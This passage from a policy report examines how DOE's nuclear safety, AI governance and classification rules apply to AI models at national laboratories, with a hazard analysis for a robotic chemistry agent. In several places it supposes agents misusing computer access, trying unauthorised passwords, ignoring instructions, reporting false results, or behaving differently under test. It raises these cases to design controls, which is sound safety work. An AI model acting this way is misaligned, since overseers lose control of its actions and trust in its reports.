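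The staff have also had trouble getting information. In January 2026 Lee (2026) told Congress that DOE had not formally refused any request but was slow to respond. She wrote to DOE that by April it had supplied only one of the five items in her complaint. In July she reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called the difficulties the most significant in the Board's history, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*.

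These refusals affect the safety of weapons as well as buildings. The Board could not finish a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The testers have to keep stray electricity away from nuclear explosive devices. The Board also did not receive many of the draft safety directives that DOE was rewriting. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board was also denied schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases.

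DOE's April slides describe a more cooperative relationship, in which the department typically gives the Board over 3,000 documents a year. That may well be true, but the total doesn't show whether the Board receives the documents it needs most. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organisation, DOE tried to restrict the Board's access once before, in 2018, and Congress responded by limiting the Secretary's power to refuse access. The public has also lost information, because the Board suspended publication of many of its routine site reports in July 2026 (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, 2026).

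## Would nuclear safety methods carry over to AI models?

Some nuclear safety methods, such as prior approval, independent review, change control and incident reporting, would suit an AI agent that runs experiments, but DOE doesn't yet require them for the models its laboratories train. Nuclear engineers also rely on known failure rates and on hazards that stay the same while people study them, and AI models have neither. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) does give the department's AI Governance Board the task of promoting accreditation bodies that would develop "Nuclear Quality standards for AI".

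### Why the nuclear rules stop at the computer room

The Code of Federal Regulations sorts DOE nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how much radioactive material they hold, because an accident could release it. Only facilities in categories 1 to 3 need an approved safety analysis. A computing centre holds essentially no radioactive material, and the definition of a nuclear facility in FindLaw's copy of the rule excludes even particle accelerators, which produce radiation. The rule therefore doesn't apply to the Aurora supercomputer or to a model trained on it.

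Nuclear safety rules could still apply to an AI model indirectly. If Idaho National Laboratory let a model adjust a reactor's cooling pumps, the lab's contractor would have to check whether the change raised an unreviewed safety question. That check would cover only what the model could do to the reactor, not whether the model could help somebody design a pathogen.

A robotic chemistry laboratory has ordinary hazards, such as solvents and moving arms, which the contractor must analyse under the five-step safety procedure in the operating contract. None of the five steps deals specifically with software that picks the next experiment, although a careful analyst would include it.

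### The federal rules for using AI

The main rules for AI in government are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government assets. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it moves robots that could seriously injure someone, or if it designs or handles hazardous chemicals.

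Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in the development reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the remaining risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can also exempt a small, short pilot by certifying it. Apart from these two exceptions, the procedure is fairly close to the nuclear one.

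However, the memorandum does not cover most of the laboratories' AI work. Its definition of an agency excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, which include 16 of the 17 laboratories. It does cover AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, so a laboratory that builds a tool for DOE headquarters is probably not exempt. AI that carries out basic or applied research is exempt unless the research aims to develop a particular application for agency use. AI in national security systems is also exempt, and the memorandum refers agencies to Defense Department and intelligence community guidelines for those systems.

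Under the memorandum, a robotic chemistry system would be presumed high-impact both because it uses robots and because it works with chemicals. But if a laboratory uses the system purely for research, none of the safeguards is required.

The same memorandum requires agencies to share with the rest of the government the models and weights they have developed, and to publish AI code where practicable. They may hold back anything that creates an identifiable risk to national security or public safety. That exception protects the public only if somebody has tested the model for such a risk.

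### DOE's own policy

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies these rules inside the department. Since April 2026, DOE's chief AI officer has had to approve every high-impact use of generative AI before it starts. For an open-source or in-house model, an official responsible for cybersecurity must also approve a security assessment. This official considers whether the system protects DOE's data and networks, and the policy does not require a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The policy leaves contractors under existing rules and doesn't apply to research or national security systems.

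The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) widened the research exemption a month after it issued the policy. The original text of 29 December 2025 exempted research unless its purpose was to develop applications for the department or the nation, "such as the Genesis Mission". DOE removed that exception in the version of 28 January 2026 and labelled the edit an administrative change. The White House memorandum still has a similar exception. An agent that the laboratories develop for DOE's own use should therefore still need the safeguards, though a scientist who read only DOE's policy would reasonably conclude that it didn't.

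Enforcement depends heavily on self-reporting. The people who run an AI system report it to the department, and a working group uses a checklist to decide whether it is high-impact. DOE's information office also asks for the checklist when it reviews a purchase, which should catch some unreported systems. The AI Governance Board oversees this process and has to meet only once a year. Its members must be federal employees. Laboratory staff can advise it as individuals but can't take part in decisions, and the Board must avoid hearing regularly from the same outsiders. These rules protect the Board's independence, but they also exclude the people who train DOE's models from membership.

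DOE's purchasing rules add little about dangerous abilities. A May 2026 acquisition letter (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) covers the White House's "unbiased AI principles", under which agencies should buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral.

In a report of 22 December 2025, DOE's inspector general called for clearer lines of authority and a comprehensive framework that reflects how the laboratories develop and deploy AI, according to MeriTalk. The generative AI policy came out a week later, but it can't serve as that framework because it exempts research.

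### No stated point at which to stop

One of AuroraGPT's eight working groups at Argonne was responsible for evaluation, including safety, according to Thakur. Besides the weapons-related questions of WMDP, the group planned to use DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, which test for problems such as toxic output, leaks of private data and false statements. The project also aimed to promote responsible AI practices, "where we can figure them out". The plan doesn't specify a test result that would stop Argonne from training the next, larger model.

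This matters little for AuroraGPT at its present size, since Argonne's staff already use much stronger models that anyone can download, but it would matter a good deal for a frontier model trained on Argonne's planned Solstice machine.

In October 2026 DOE released Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance for AI coding tools (ExecutiveGov, 2026). A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task requires it. For example, if a researcher asks for a safety evaluation of some code, the tool can load the procedure that laboratory experts wrote. Other skills cover testing and monitoring agents. This is a sensible way to spread good practice, because programmers get the advice while writing code. But installing the package is optional, and an agent can fail to follow the advice.

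None of these documents names an ability that a laboratory's model must not have, or a condition for halting a training run. The Genesis Mission recommends a kill switch for agents that control equipment. The switch would stop an agent at work, but it doesn't address whether a laboratory should train a more capable one.

### A safety analysis for a robotic chemist

A laboratory might build an agent to find better battery electrolytes. The agent would plan the work with a language model, run simulations on a supercomputer and send recipes to robots that mix and test samples day and night. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) warns that such systems could connect "scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". King, who helped build Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast, is otherwise enthusiastic about these systems.

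A nuclear analyst would start with the worst outcome if no control worked, because that shows which controls matter most. An outline for the chemist might look like this, with invented limits:

| Hazard | Worst outcome without controls | Controls | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture heats out of control | An explosion or fire kills staff | Software that rejects incompatible ingredients; a heat sensor that cuts the power without involving the agent; shielded vessels | 5 grams of reacting material per vessel; no work while the sensor is off |
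| The agent makes a poison, by mistake or at a user's request | A release or a stolen sample kills people outside the building | Screening of products and by-products; checks on users; no stock of key ingredients for chemical weapons | A chemist signs for any molecule outside the approved family |
| The agent misuses its computer access | It wrecks other projects, leaks data or attacks outside systems | Passwords that expire after each job; no open internet access; a monitor that the agent can't alter | A fixed list of programs; a daily cap on node-hours; all work stops if the monitor fails |
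| The agent reports a false result | Other teams and agents build on the error for months | Expert review; a second instrument that the agent doesn't control | No unconfirmed result enters the shared database |

Several of these controls follow *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a DOE-funded roadmap from Oak Ridge. It calls for laboratories to test an agent's plans on a simulated copy of the equipment and to screen experiments before robots carry them out. It also recommends independent measurements before any high-consequence action, because an agent can reason soundly from false assumptions about the world. Experiment screening is still largely voluntary, and the roadmap makes it a goal for the coming year.

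A false result like the one in the last row has already occurred at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab. Its team reported dozens of newly made compounds. Later analysis showed that many were versions of known materials and that the automated interpretation of the measurements fell below the standard of a human expert. One compound had also been in the training data. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that none of these errors required a fault in the robots. The journal published a correction in 2026.

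The 5-gram limit is the part of the outline closest to nuclear practice. If no mixture of the stocked chemicals can release more than 4 kilojoules per gram, roughly the energy of TNT, the worst explosion in one vessel releases

$$5\ \text{g} \times 4\ \text{kJ/g} = 20\ \text{kJ}$$

Engineers can build a shield for an explosion of that size. They would also have to place the vessels far enough apart that an explosion in one couldn't set off another, much as plutonium workers keep batches apart. If the dispensing equipment physically can't deliver more than 5 grams, the limit holds whatever recipe the agent proposes, so nobody has to predict how the agent will behave.

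The agent's computer access has no equivalent limit. A cap on node-hours limits how much computing the agent can waste, but with a stolen password it could do enormous damage in a few seconds. Mass is also a poor measure of a poison's danger, since some poisons kill in tiny amounts. And if the agent leaks a recipe, the harm doesn't depend on how much of the substance the laboratory made.

### Which changes would need a new review?

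Some triggers for approval are obvious from nuclear practice. The contractor should ask for approval before it stocks new kinds of chemicals, installs larger vessels, connects another instrument, or lets the agent run longer without supervision. It should also ask before it widens network access or adds a new group of users, because both change who could misuse the system and how.

A new language model should also need approval, even if its developer presents it as a routine upgrade. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that most agents now in use depend on a few companies' proprietary models, and they argue that laboratories should test and retire models as carefully as they do instruments. A company that hosts a model could replace it overnight, leaving the laboratory with an analysis of an agent that no longer exists. To prevent this, the laboratory would need a contract that guarantees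 notice or lets it keep the old version.

The White House memorandum's definition of a "significant modification" is a useful test for such changes. It covers any change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, including a change of purpose or setting, even if the software stays the same. It would also cover a new tool or better instructions that made the same weights much more capable.

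New information can require a revised safety analysis, just as new equipment can. If another laboratory found that the model could write text that got an unsafe recipe past the recipe checker, the contractor would have to make the robots safe, tell DOE and revise the analysis, as it would after finding an error in a nuclear safety analysis.

The main practical difficulty is that companies release new models every few months. If DOE did a full review each time, scientists would be stuck with old models or reviewers would start approving new ones without proper scrutiny. DOE could instead approve limits that hold for any model, such as the 5-gram limit, along with a fixed set of tests for each new version. A version that did far better than its predecessor on tests of dangerous chemistry should get a full review, since the original analysis was based on a less capable agent.

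### Where the analogy fails

Engineers know roughly how often a type of pump fails because thousands of them have run for years in similar conditions. A new agent has no such record, so reviewers would have to rely on tests. If it completes $n$ independent trials without a dangerous failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate $p$ is below about

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers could claim that a model fails fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a year might still fail ten times. A claim of fewer than one failure in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, and it would hold only if the real work resembled the tests.

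Several controls together can work better than one. If a recipe checker and a heat sensor each fail once in 1,000 dangerous cases, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in only one case in a million. Unrelated failures are a reasonable assumption for software and a sensor, but a poor one for a language model that monitors another language model, because the two may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

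Plutonium also behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected. King lists the honesty of nature among the advantages of using AI in science, because the physical world doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. Someone testing a language model can't count on that. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a pressure reading from a tank. People can also attack the agent on purpose, and a malicious user, unlike an earthquake, will look for the weakest control.

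The methods that carry over best don't depend on a precise failure rate. One is independent review, which the nuclear rules treat more strictly than the AI rules do. The Code of Federal Regulations prints *Safety Basis Requirements* (2011) alongside a requirement that independent assessors have enough authority and "freedom from line management". For an AI model, that would mean that the testers don't report to a manager who has a deadline to finish the model. The White House memorandum requires only that the reviewer wasn't involved in development, so the reviewer could still work for that manager.

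Incident reporting would need a bigger change. DOE's policy on generative AI requires people to tell the chief AI officer about unanticipated incidents with "a legal or binding significant effect". If the robotic chemist tried a password it wasn't supposed to have and the login failed, it's not clear that anyone would have to report it. Nuclear contractors already report many near misses in their own work.

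### What the companies do

The leading companies have paid far more attention than the laboratories to assessing a model's abilities before anyone decides how to use it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new routes to such harm, so the safeguards must be in place during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks.

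A company can also apply safeguards before it is sure that a model needs them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for its ability to help with weapons. Cautious nuclear analysts likewise assume the worse case when the evidence is unclear.

Companies publish much of their evidence in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its tests, weaknesses and safeguards. The company chooses the tests, interprets the results and can revise its thresholds. Outside testers often take part, but they normally can't veto a release. Still, publishing a system card for its own model would be a step forward for a laboratory, because it would have to run the tests first.

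A safety case has to argue from the evidence to a conclusion, not just list test results. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The robotic chemist's owners might begin by arguing that its model is too weak to plan how to make a nerve agent. Once a better model could do so, they would have to show that the screening and the locked stockroom were enough.

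In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. These are harder to write than a case for a finished product because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to predict its abilities from smaller models, test it at intervals during the run and decide in advance which results would stop the training. The rough nuclear equivalent is DOE's rule that a contractor must normally get approval of a preliminary safety analysis before starting to build a major nuclear facility, then complete the analysis before operating it.

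A safety case can also fail badly. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft was safe after the type had flown for decades. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model whose predecessors had caused no trouble.

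The companies are clearly ahead in testing for dangerous abilities, setting thresholds and publishing results. If the laboratories applied their nuclear methods to AI, they would be ahead in other respects. A federal official outside the contractor would have to approve the system before it ran, and the contractor would be bound by the system's limits and need permission to change the model. The laboratories also have much more experience with hazardous equipment. A laboratory that put a company's model in charge of the robotic chemist would need the company's test results to know what the model can do, and its own analysis to know what could happen once the model had robots, solvents and a supercomputer.

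## What would classification change?

Classification would make a laboratory's model harder to steal and much harder for outsiders to check. If a laboratory trained a model on nuclear weapons data, it would almost certainly have to keep the weights secret, and only people with a security clearance and a work-related reason could test the model. Neither DOE nor NNSA appears to have published a rule for such weights, so the best guide is how they treat documents.

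### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons data are secret because of their subject, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official decides that releasing them would do harm. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the 1954 Atomic Energy Act's definition, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless DOE has declassified the data or removed them from the category.

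Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. On a strict reading of the law, a physicist who works out a better bomb design at home has created Restricted Data before any official sees it. According to *Born secret*, scholars consider this doctrine unique in American law because it can make discussing already public information a crime.

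DOE's own rules are less absolute. Under the eCFR regulation *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, DOE's director of classification decides whether a new kind of information is Restricted Data (RD). The director weighs the possible help to an enemy or a terrorist against the benefit to the public, and can't classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need. DOE presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and magnetic fusion are open subjects, so most of the Genesis Mission's science should never involve Restricted Data. Plutonium's properties at ordinary temperature and pressure are also generally open, but its properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are generally secret if they are useful mainly for weapons.

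To see most weapons data, a person needs DOE's Q clearance, which requires a background investigation. They must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. A designer with a Q clearance can't browse the files on a warhead she doesn't work on.

### Would the weights be secret too?

A file is classified if it contains classified information, but nobody can tell whether a model does by looking at the billions of numbers that make it up. People can sometimes extract training data from a model, however. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word. A model trained on weapons reports might do the same. Even if testers failed to extract a secret, a more patient thief might succeed.

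The answer is clearer for a surrogate model, a fast substitute for a slow simulation. If Los Alamos trained one on simulations of plutonium inside an exploding weapon, anyone with the weights could enter a pressure and a temperature and read off a secret property of the metal. The weights would be about as sensitive as the simulations. Training a model to refuse weapons questions wouldn't help much, since a thief with the weights could train it to stop refusing.

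A more practical problem is reviewing the model's outputs. Before a document leaves a classified system, a trained reviewer normally checks it against DOE's classification guides. A scientist may write a few reports a month, but an AI agent can produce thousands of log entries a day. The laboratory would probably treat all of them as classified until someone had time to review them, so a harmless result about corrosion could stay unreleased for months.

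Training also removes the barriers between projects. Secret documents are kept in separate folders with separate access lists, but a model trained on all of them has one set of weights and might use any document to answer any user. A laboratory could train a separate model for each group, but this would be expensive and give each model less data. For many uses, it would probably be better to leave the secret documents out of training and let the model look up only the files that the current user is allowed to open. The prompts and answers would still be secret, but the weights wouldn't contain Restricted Data.

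The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, has issued a notice on using classified information with AI that asks agencies to update their own policies (ISOO, 2026). Restricted Data has its own law and regulation, so DOE would naturally decide how classification applies to model weights. DOE's policy on generative AI doesn't apply to national security systems.

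If a model's weights are classified, improvements can move only from unclassified networks to classified ones. Livermore could copy an open-weight model such as Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) onto a classified network and train it on weapons data, but it could not move the trained copy back. If Livermore's staff found that the original model gave dangerous advice about explosives, they would have to remove any classified information from the example before warning the model's developer.

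### When harmless facts add up to a secret

DOE can also classify a combination of facts that are unclassified on their own, which the wider regulation in eCFR covers as classification by association or compilation. For example, DOE presumes that the mere presence of a material at a site is unclassified. But suppose one public report shows that a DOE site handles a certain rare metal, and another shows that the site makes one part for a certain warhead. Anyone who reads both reports can guess what the part contains, and that may be classified.

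In the best-known dispute over this kind of work, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information from someone else, so no higher court decided whether the government can stop such private work.

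A language model can take in far more public material than Morland could. DOE's regulation allows the department to classify information that a private party has generated without a government contract. Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can do this, in writing, and DOE must publish a notice of the decision, though not the details. In principle, the Secretary could use this power on a company's model that had worked out a weapon design, but DOE isn't known to have done so.

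The laboratories face the problem more directly because they are supplying material for an open-weight model. Under Arcee AI's plan for GS1, laboratory material enters the programme only after DOE's release review. Outside contributors describe their material in a public form without submitting the material itself. Their applications must then pass five gates: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for expert evaluation, technical integration, and final selection.

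The five gates are sensible checks on each contribution, but none of them tests what the trained model can combine. Reviewers could not determine this by reading the data, because the roughly 100 million papers in AuroraGPT's plan would make about 5 × 10^15 possible pairs. The practical way to look for a dangerous combination is to question the finished model.

Cleared experts would have to question the model about nuclear weapons, because only they know the right answers. If the model gave a right answer, DOE could withhold the weights, but explaining why would confirm that one of the model's answers was correct.

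### What the Genesis Mission order requires

The order's security rules mainly concern who gets access. As published in the Federal Register, it requires the platform to meet the government's standards for classification, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. DOE must also set "uniform and stringent" rules for outside collaborators who use its data, models or computers, including compliance with export controls. Everyone who wants access must meet "the highest standards of vetting and authorization".

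The order doesn't specify what the vetting should consist of. LawAI, a legal research organisation, observed that the order also doesn't refer to any new or existing regulations on these points. DOE could therefore run a full background check on every user, or accept a university login and a signed form.

Vetting also can't limit who uses GS1 once Arcee has published the weights. The order requires standard agreements for sharing models with partners but sets no conditions for releasing a model to the public.

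### AI on the classified networks

The best-documented AI system on a classified laboratory network is OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that moved to a classified network that year. The three weapons laboratories share Venado, and their planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats.

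Venado is large enough to run or adapt such a model, but not to train a frontier model. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU chips. At about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip and 25% utilisation, it would deliver about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or about 1% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

NNSA is also moving some secret work to a commercial cloud. In January 2026 it gave Amazon Web Services (AWS) $10 million, part of a $30 million contract, for a pilot to test AI in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. In June, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data, where its first Genesis Mission projects will run.

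FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, describing his job as running "the dark side" of the Mission. He said the agency had been the world's leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years, but that the government could no longer set the pace with AI. He compared AI to a river in which industry is in the fastest water and an agency that builds its own separate system drifts towards the bank. His point about speed is fair, but classified computing has always depended on keeping systems separate, so NNSA has to give up some speed or some of that separation.

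Little is public about AI in weapons design. Although the Mission's challenges include designing weapons components, NNSA has not announced any that AI agents helped to design. Its public example is Aires Tide, which NNSA (2026) describes as a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle. Engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing faster and at lower cost. A test vehicle is much easier to check than a part of a warhead, because engineers can fly it. For an AI-designed part of the nuclear explosive itself, they would have to rely on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

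### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had close ties with the laboratories before 2026. FedScoop reported that it had offered its model Claude to all of Livermore's staff, as many as 10,000 people. It had also worked with NNSA on a tool to detect when people were using AI for nuclear weapons work.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DOE began reviewing all its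 Anthropic contracts, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Buntz (2026) found in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that some federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could keep using Claude.

On 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order, a federal judge suspended the ban. The GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, then restored access to Anthropic's models. In August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that DOE's own order was also unlawful. DOE may still drop the company for lawful reasons. However, an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic temporary protection in a related case, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

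It isn't clear how soon NNSA's teams restarted their work. By October relations had recovered enough for Anthropic to pledge $150 million over three years to research at federal agencies, including work with federal laboratories on fusion and quantum computing, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. But a laboratory had learned that it could lose a model overnight because of an argument between its developer and another department, which is one practical reason to want open weights or a model of its own.

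The case also showed how little a company can see of its model on a secret government system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't read the Defense Department's prompts or change or shut down a model there. Software scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't block anything. To fix a fault, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. DOE's classified networks probably work similarly. These limits protect the government from a hostile supplier, but they also mean that the laboratory has to notice if a cleared employee misuses the model, because the company that best understands it can't see the prompts.

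### Does secrecy keep the weights safe?

A laboratory's classified network almost certainly protects model weights from remote hackers better than a company's servers do. The network has no ordinary connection to the internet, and everyone who uses it has undergone a background investigation. Companies also guard the servers that hold their weights, but those servers have to process requests from millions of strangers.

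The laboratories' most damaging security cases have involved insiders. In 1999 investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, of giving China the design of an American warhead. They never proved it, but they found that he had copied weapons software and data from the secure network to an open one and then onto portable tapes, some of which they never recovered. Lee spent nine months in jail before he pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. A presidential advisory board concluded that DOE could not reform its own security, and Congress created NNSA in 1999 to manage the weapons programme.

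Security lapses continued under the new agency. In 2006, police investigating drugs at a trailer home in Los Alamos found classified documents from the laboratory, some on memory sticks. A contractor's employee who was scanning old records had taken them home.

These cases are a warning for anyone who plans to keep a valuable model at a laboratory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, and one with 400 billion takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Lee had to copy many separate files, but a single file of weights could hold much of what a whole division had learned. The laboratory would need to disable ports, require two people for any large transfer, and watch for unusual copying. These precautions are more important with NNSA's new cloud, which is meant to connect sites that used to be separate,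 though NNSA says it maintains the necessary boundaries between them.

### Who could check a secret model?

If a model describes how to build part of a bomb, a cleared weapons designer can tell whether the part would work, while an outsider can judge only whether the description sounds plausible. This is why companies have asked for the government's help, and NNSA began testing an Anthropic model in April 2024, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

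Few people could test a classified model. A university group that studies deception in language models could not examine it, and neither could most of the independent organisations that test company models. Clearances take time. The Defense Department took 18 months to vet Anthropic for work with Top Secret information. At that pace, several generations of a model might pass before a small non-profit's staff could test one.

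Some people with the right skills do have clearances. When OpenAI agreed to put a model on Venado, it said its cleared researchers would review how the laboratories used the model and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Their expertise is useful, but OpenAI supplies the model, so their review isn't an independent check.

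Officials have also used secrecy to hide mistakes. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo ordered staff to classify documents about medical experiments on people if they might turn the public against the agency or lead to lawsuits. Some of the experiments involved injecting hospital patients with plutonium. The memo stayed secret until the 1990s.

DOE's regulation, as published in the eCFR, now forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also forbids withholding information that concerns only public or worker health and safety. Anyone with access to classified information can challenge its classification without fear of punishment, and the agency must give an initial response within 60 days.

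The ban would help less with an AI incident than with a chemical spill. Suppose an agent on a classified network ignored an instruction and altered a weapons simulation. The record of the incident would contain the simulation as well as safety information, so an official could keep all of it secret in good faith. Outsiders who had never heard of the incident couldn't challenge that decision.

### How companies' secrets differ

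Companies also rarely publish the weights of their best models, the training data or the amount of compute. But a company can show an outside tester almost anything once the tester has signed a confidentiality agreement, and it can quickly decide to make a secret public. Employees may go to prison for revealing Restricted Data, a heavier penalty than the firing or lawsuit they may face for revealing a trade secret.

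| | Open-weight science model | Company's closed model | Model trained on Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | The company keeps them on its servers | Almost certainly secret |
| Training data | Partly public | Mostly secret | Secret |
| Test results | Technical report | System card | Cleared readers, unless DOE releases a summary |
| Possible testers | Anyone with enough hardware | Customers and invited experts | Cleared people with a need to know |

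DOE could narrow the difference without publishing any secrets. Its classification regulation already provides for classified addendums, separate attachments that hold the secret parts of a document so that the rest can stay open. A laboratory could publish a system card this way. The open part would list the kinds of tests, who ran them, how many problems they found and what the laboratory changed. The addendum would contain the weapons questions and the model's answers.

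## How does congressional funding steer the work?

Congress pays for most of the laboratories' work, but it rarely decides which AI models they build. It has more control over how fast DOE can expand. DOE requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and appropriators in both chambers rejected the request. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a final budget, so DOE was running the Genesis Mission with funding at the previous year's level and free computing from companies.

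### How money reaches a laboratory

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October. The president sent Congress the fiscal 2027 budget request on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Authorising committees write the laws that create programmes and define their purpose, while appropriations committees write the bills that let an agency spend. An authorisation provides no money by itself, and Congress often funds programmes that lack a current one. In the House, the Science Committee is the authorising committee for DOE's civilian research and oversees about $12.5 billion of the department's annual budget, according to its *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

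Congress funds DOE through the annual Energy and Water bill. An explanatory statement or report usually accompanies the bill and gives further directions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* explains. Unlike the bill, this document mostly doesn't become law, but DOE has good reason to follow it because the same committees write the next year's bill.

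Congress used both the fiscal 2026 funding bill and its accompanying report to direct DOE. The bill specified which overhead rates DOE should apply to research awards, according to Holland & Knight's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026). The instruction not to cancel awards because the department's priorities had changed appeared only in the report, although the Senate had earlier wanted limits on cancellations in the law.

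After the president signs the bill, the White House budget office releases the money, DOE's programme offices divide it, and the department adds each laboratory's share to that laboratory's operating contract. Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the office that pays for Aurora, had $1.1 billion for fiscal 2026. It can support a new AI model from that budget without Congress voting on the model.

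### Money the laboratories direct themselves

A laboratory can also start a project that no DOE office has asked for. It adds a small charge to its funded work and spends the proceeds on its own scientists' ideas, through a program called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). The limit at the science laboratories is about 6% of the budget, which for Argonne, with just over $1 billion, would be roughly $60 million a year. DOE has to approve the projects, and it reports on the program to Congress, but the projects don't have their own budget lines.

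LDRD probably paid for much of the early work on AuroraGPT, since Argonne began it as an internal project before DOE had a programme for such models. The computing time came partly through INCITE, which doesn't charge scientists for open research. Argonne could therefore plan a series of models with up to 400 billion parameters without asking Congress for funding.

This freedom lets a scientist pursue a new idea without waiting a year or more for the budget process. But it also means that Congress may not debate a laboratory's model until after the model exists. The sums are large enough for this to matter. The roughly $20 million Arcee spent training Trinity Large is a third of what Argonne could raise in a year, although a director is unlikely to spend that much of the fund on one model. LDRD couldn't pay for the data centre that a frontier model needs.

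### The $1.2 billion request

DOE created its Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum before Congress had agreed to fund it. The office oversees the Genesis Mission, and $1.2 billion in funding would have helped it set up several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

Accounts of where the money would come from differ. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration wanted to use unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee describes it as a reallocation from the Office of Science, which the same request would have cut by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion. In either case, the total for DOE's science offices would have stayed close to its 2026 level, at about $8.4 billion, while its distribution changed a great deal:

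| Office of Science programme | Fiscal 2026 | Request for 2027 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | $1,116 million | $1,104 million | About $1,180 million |
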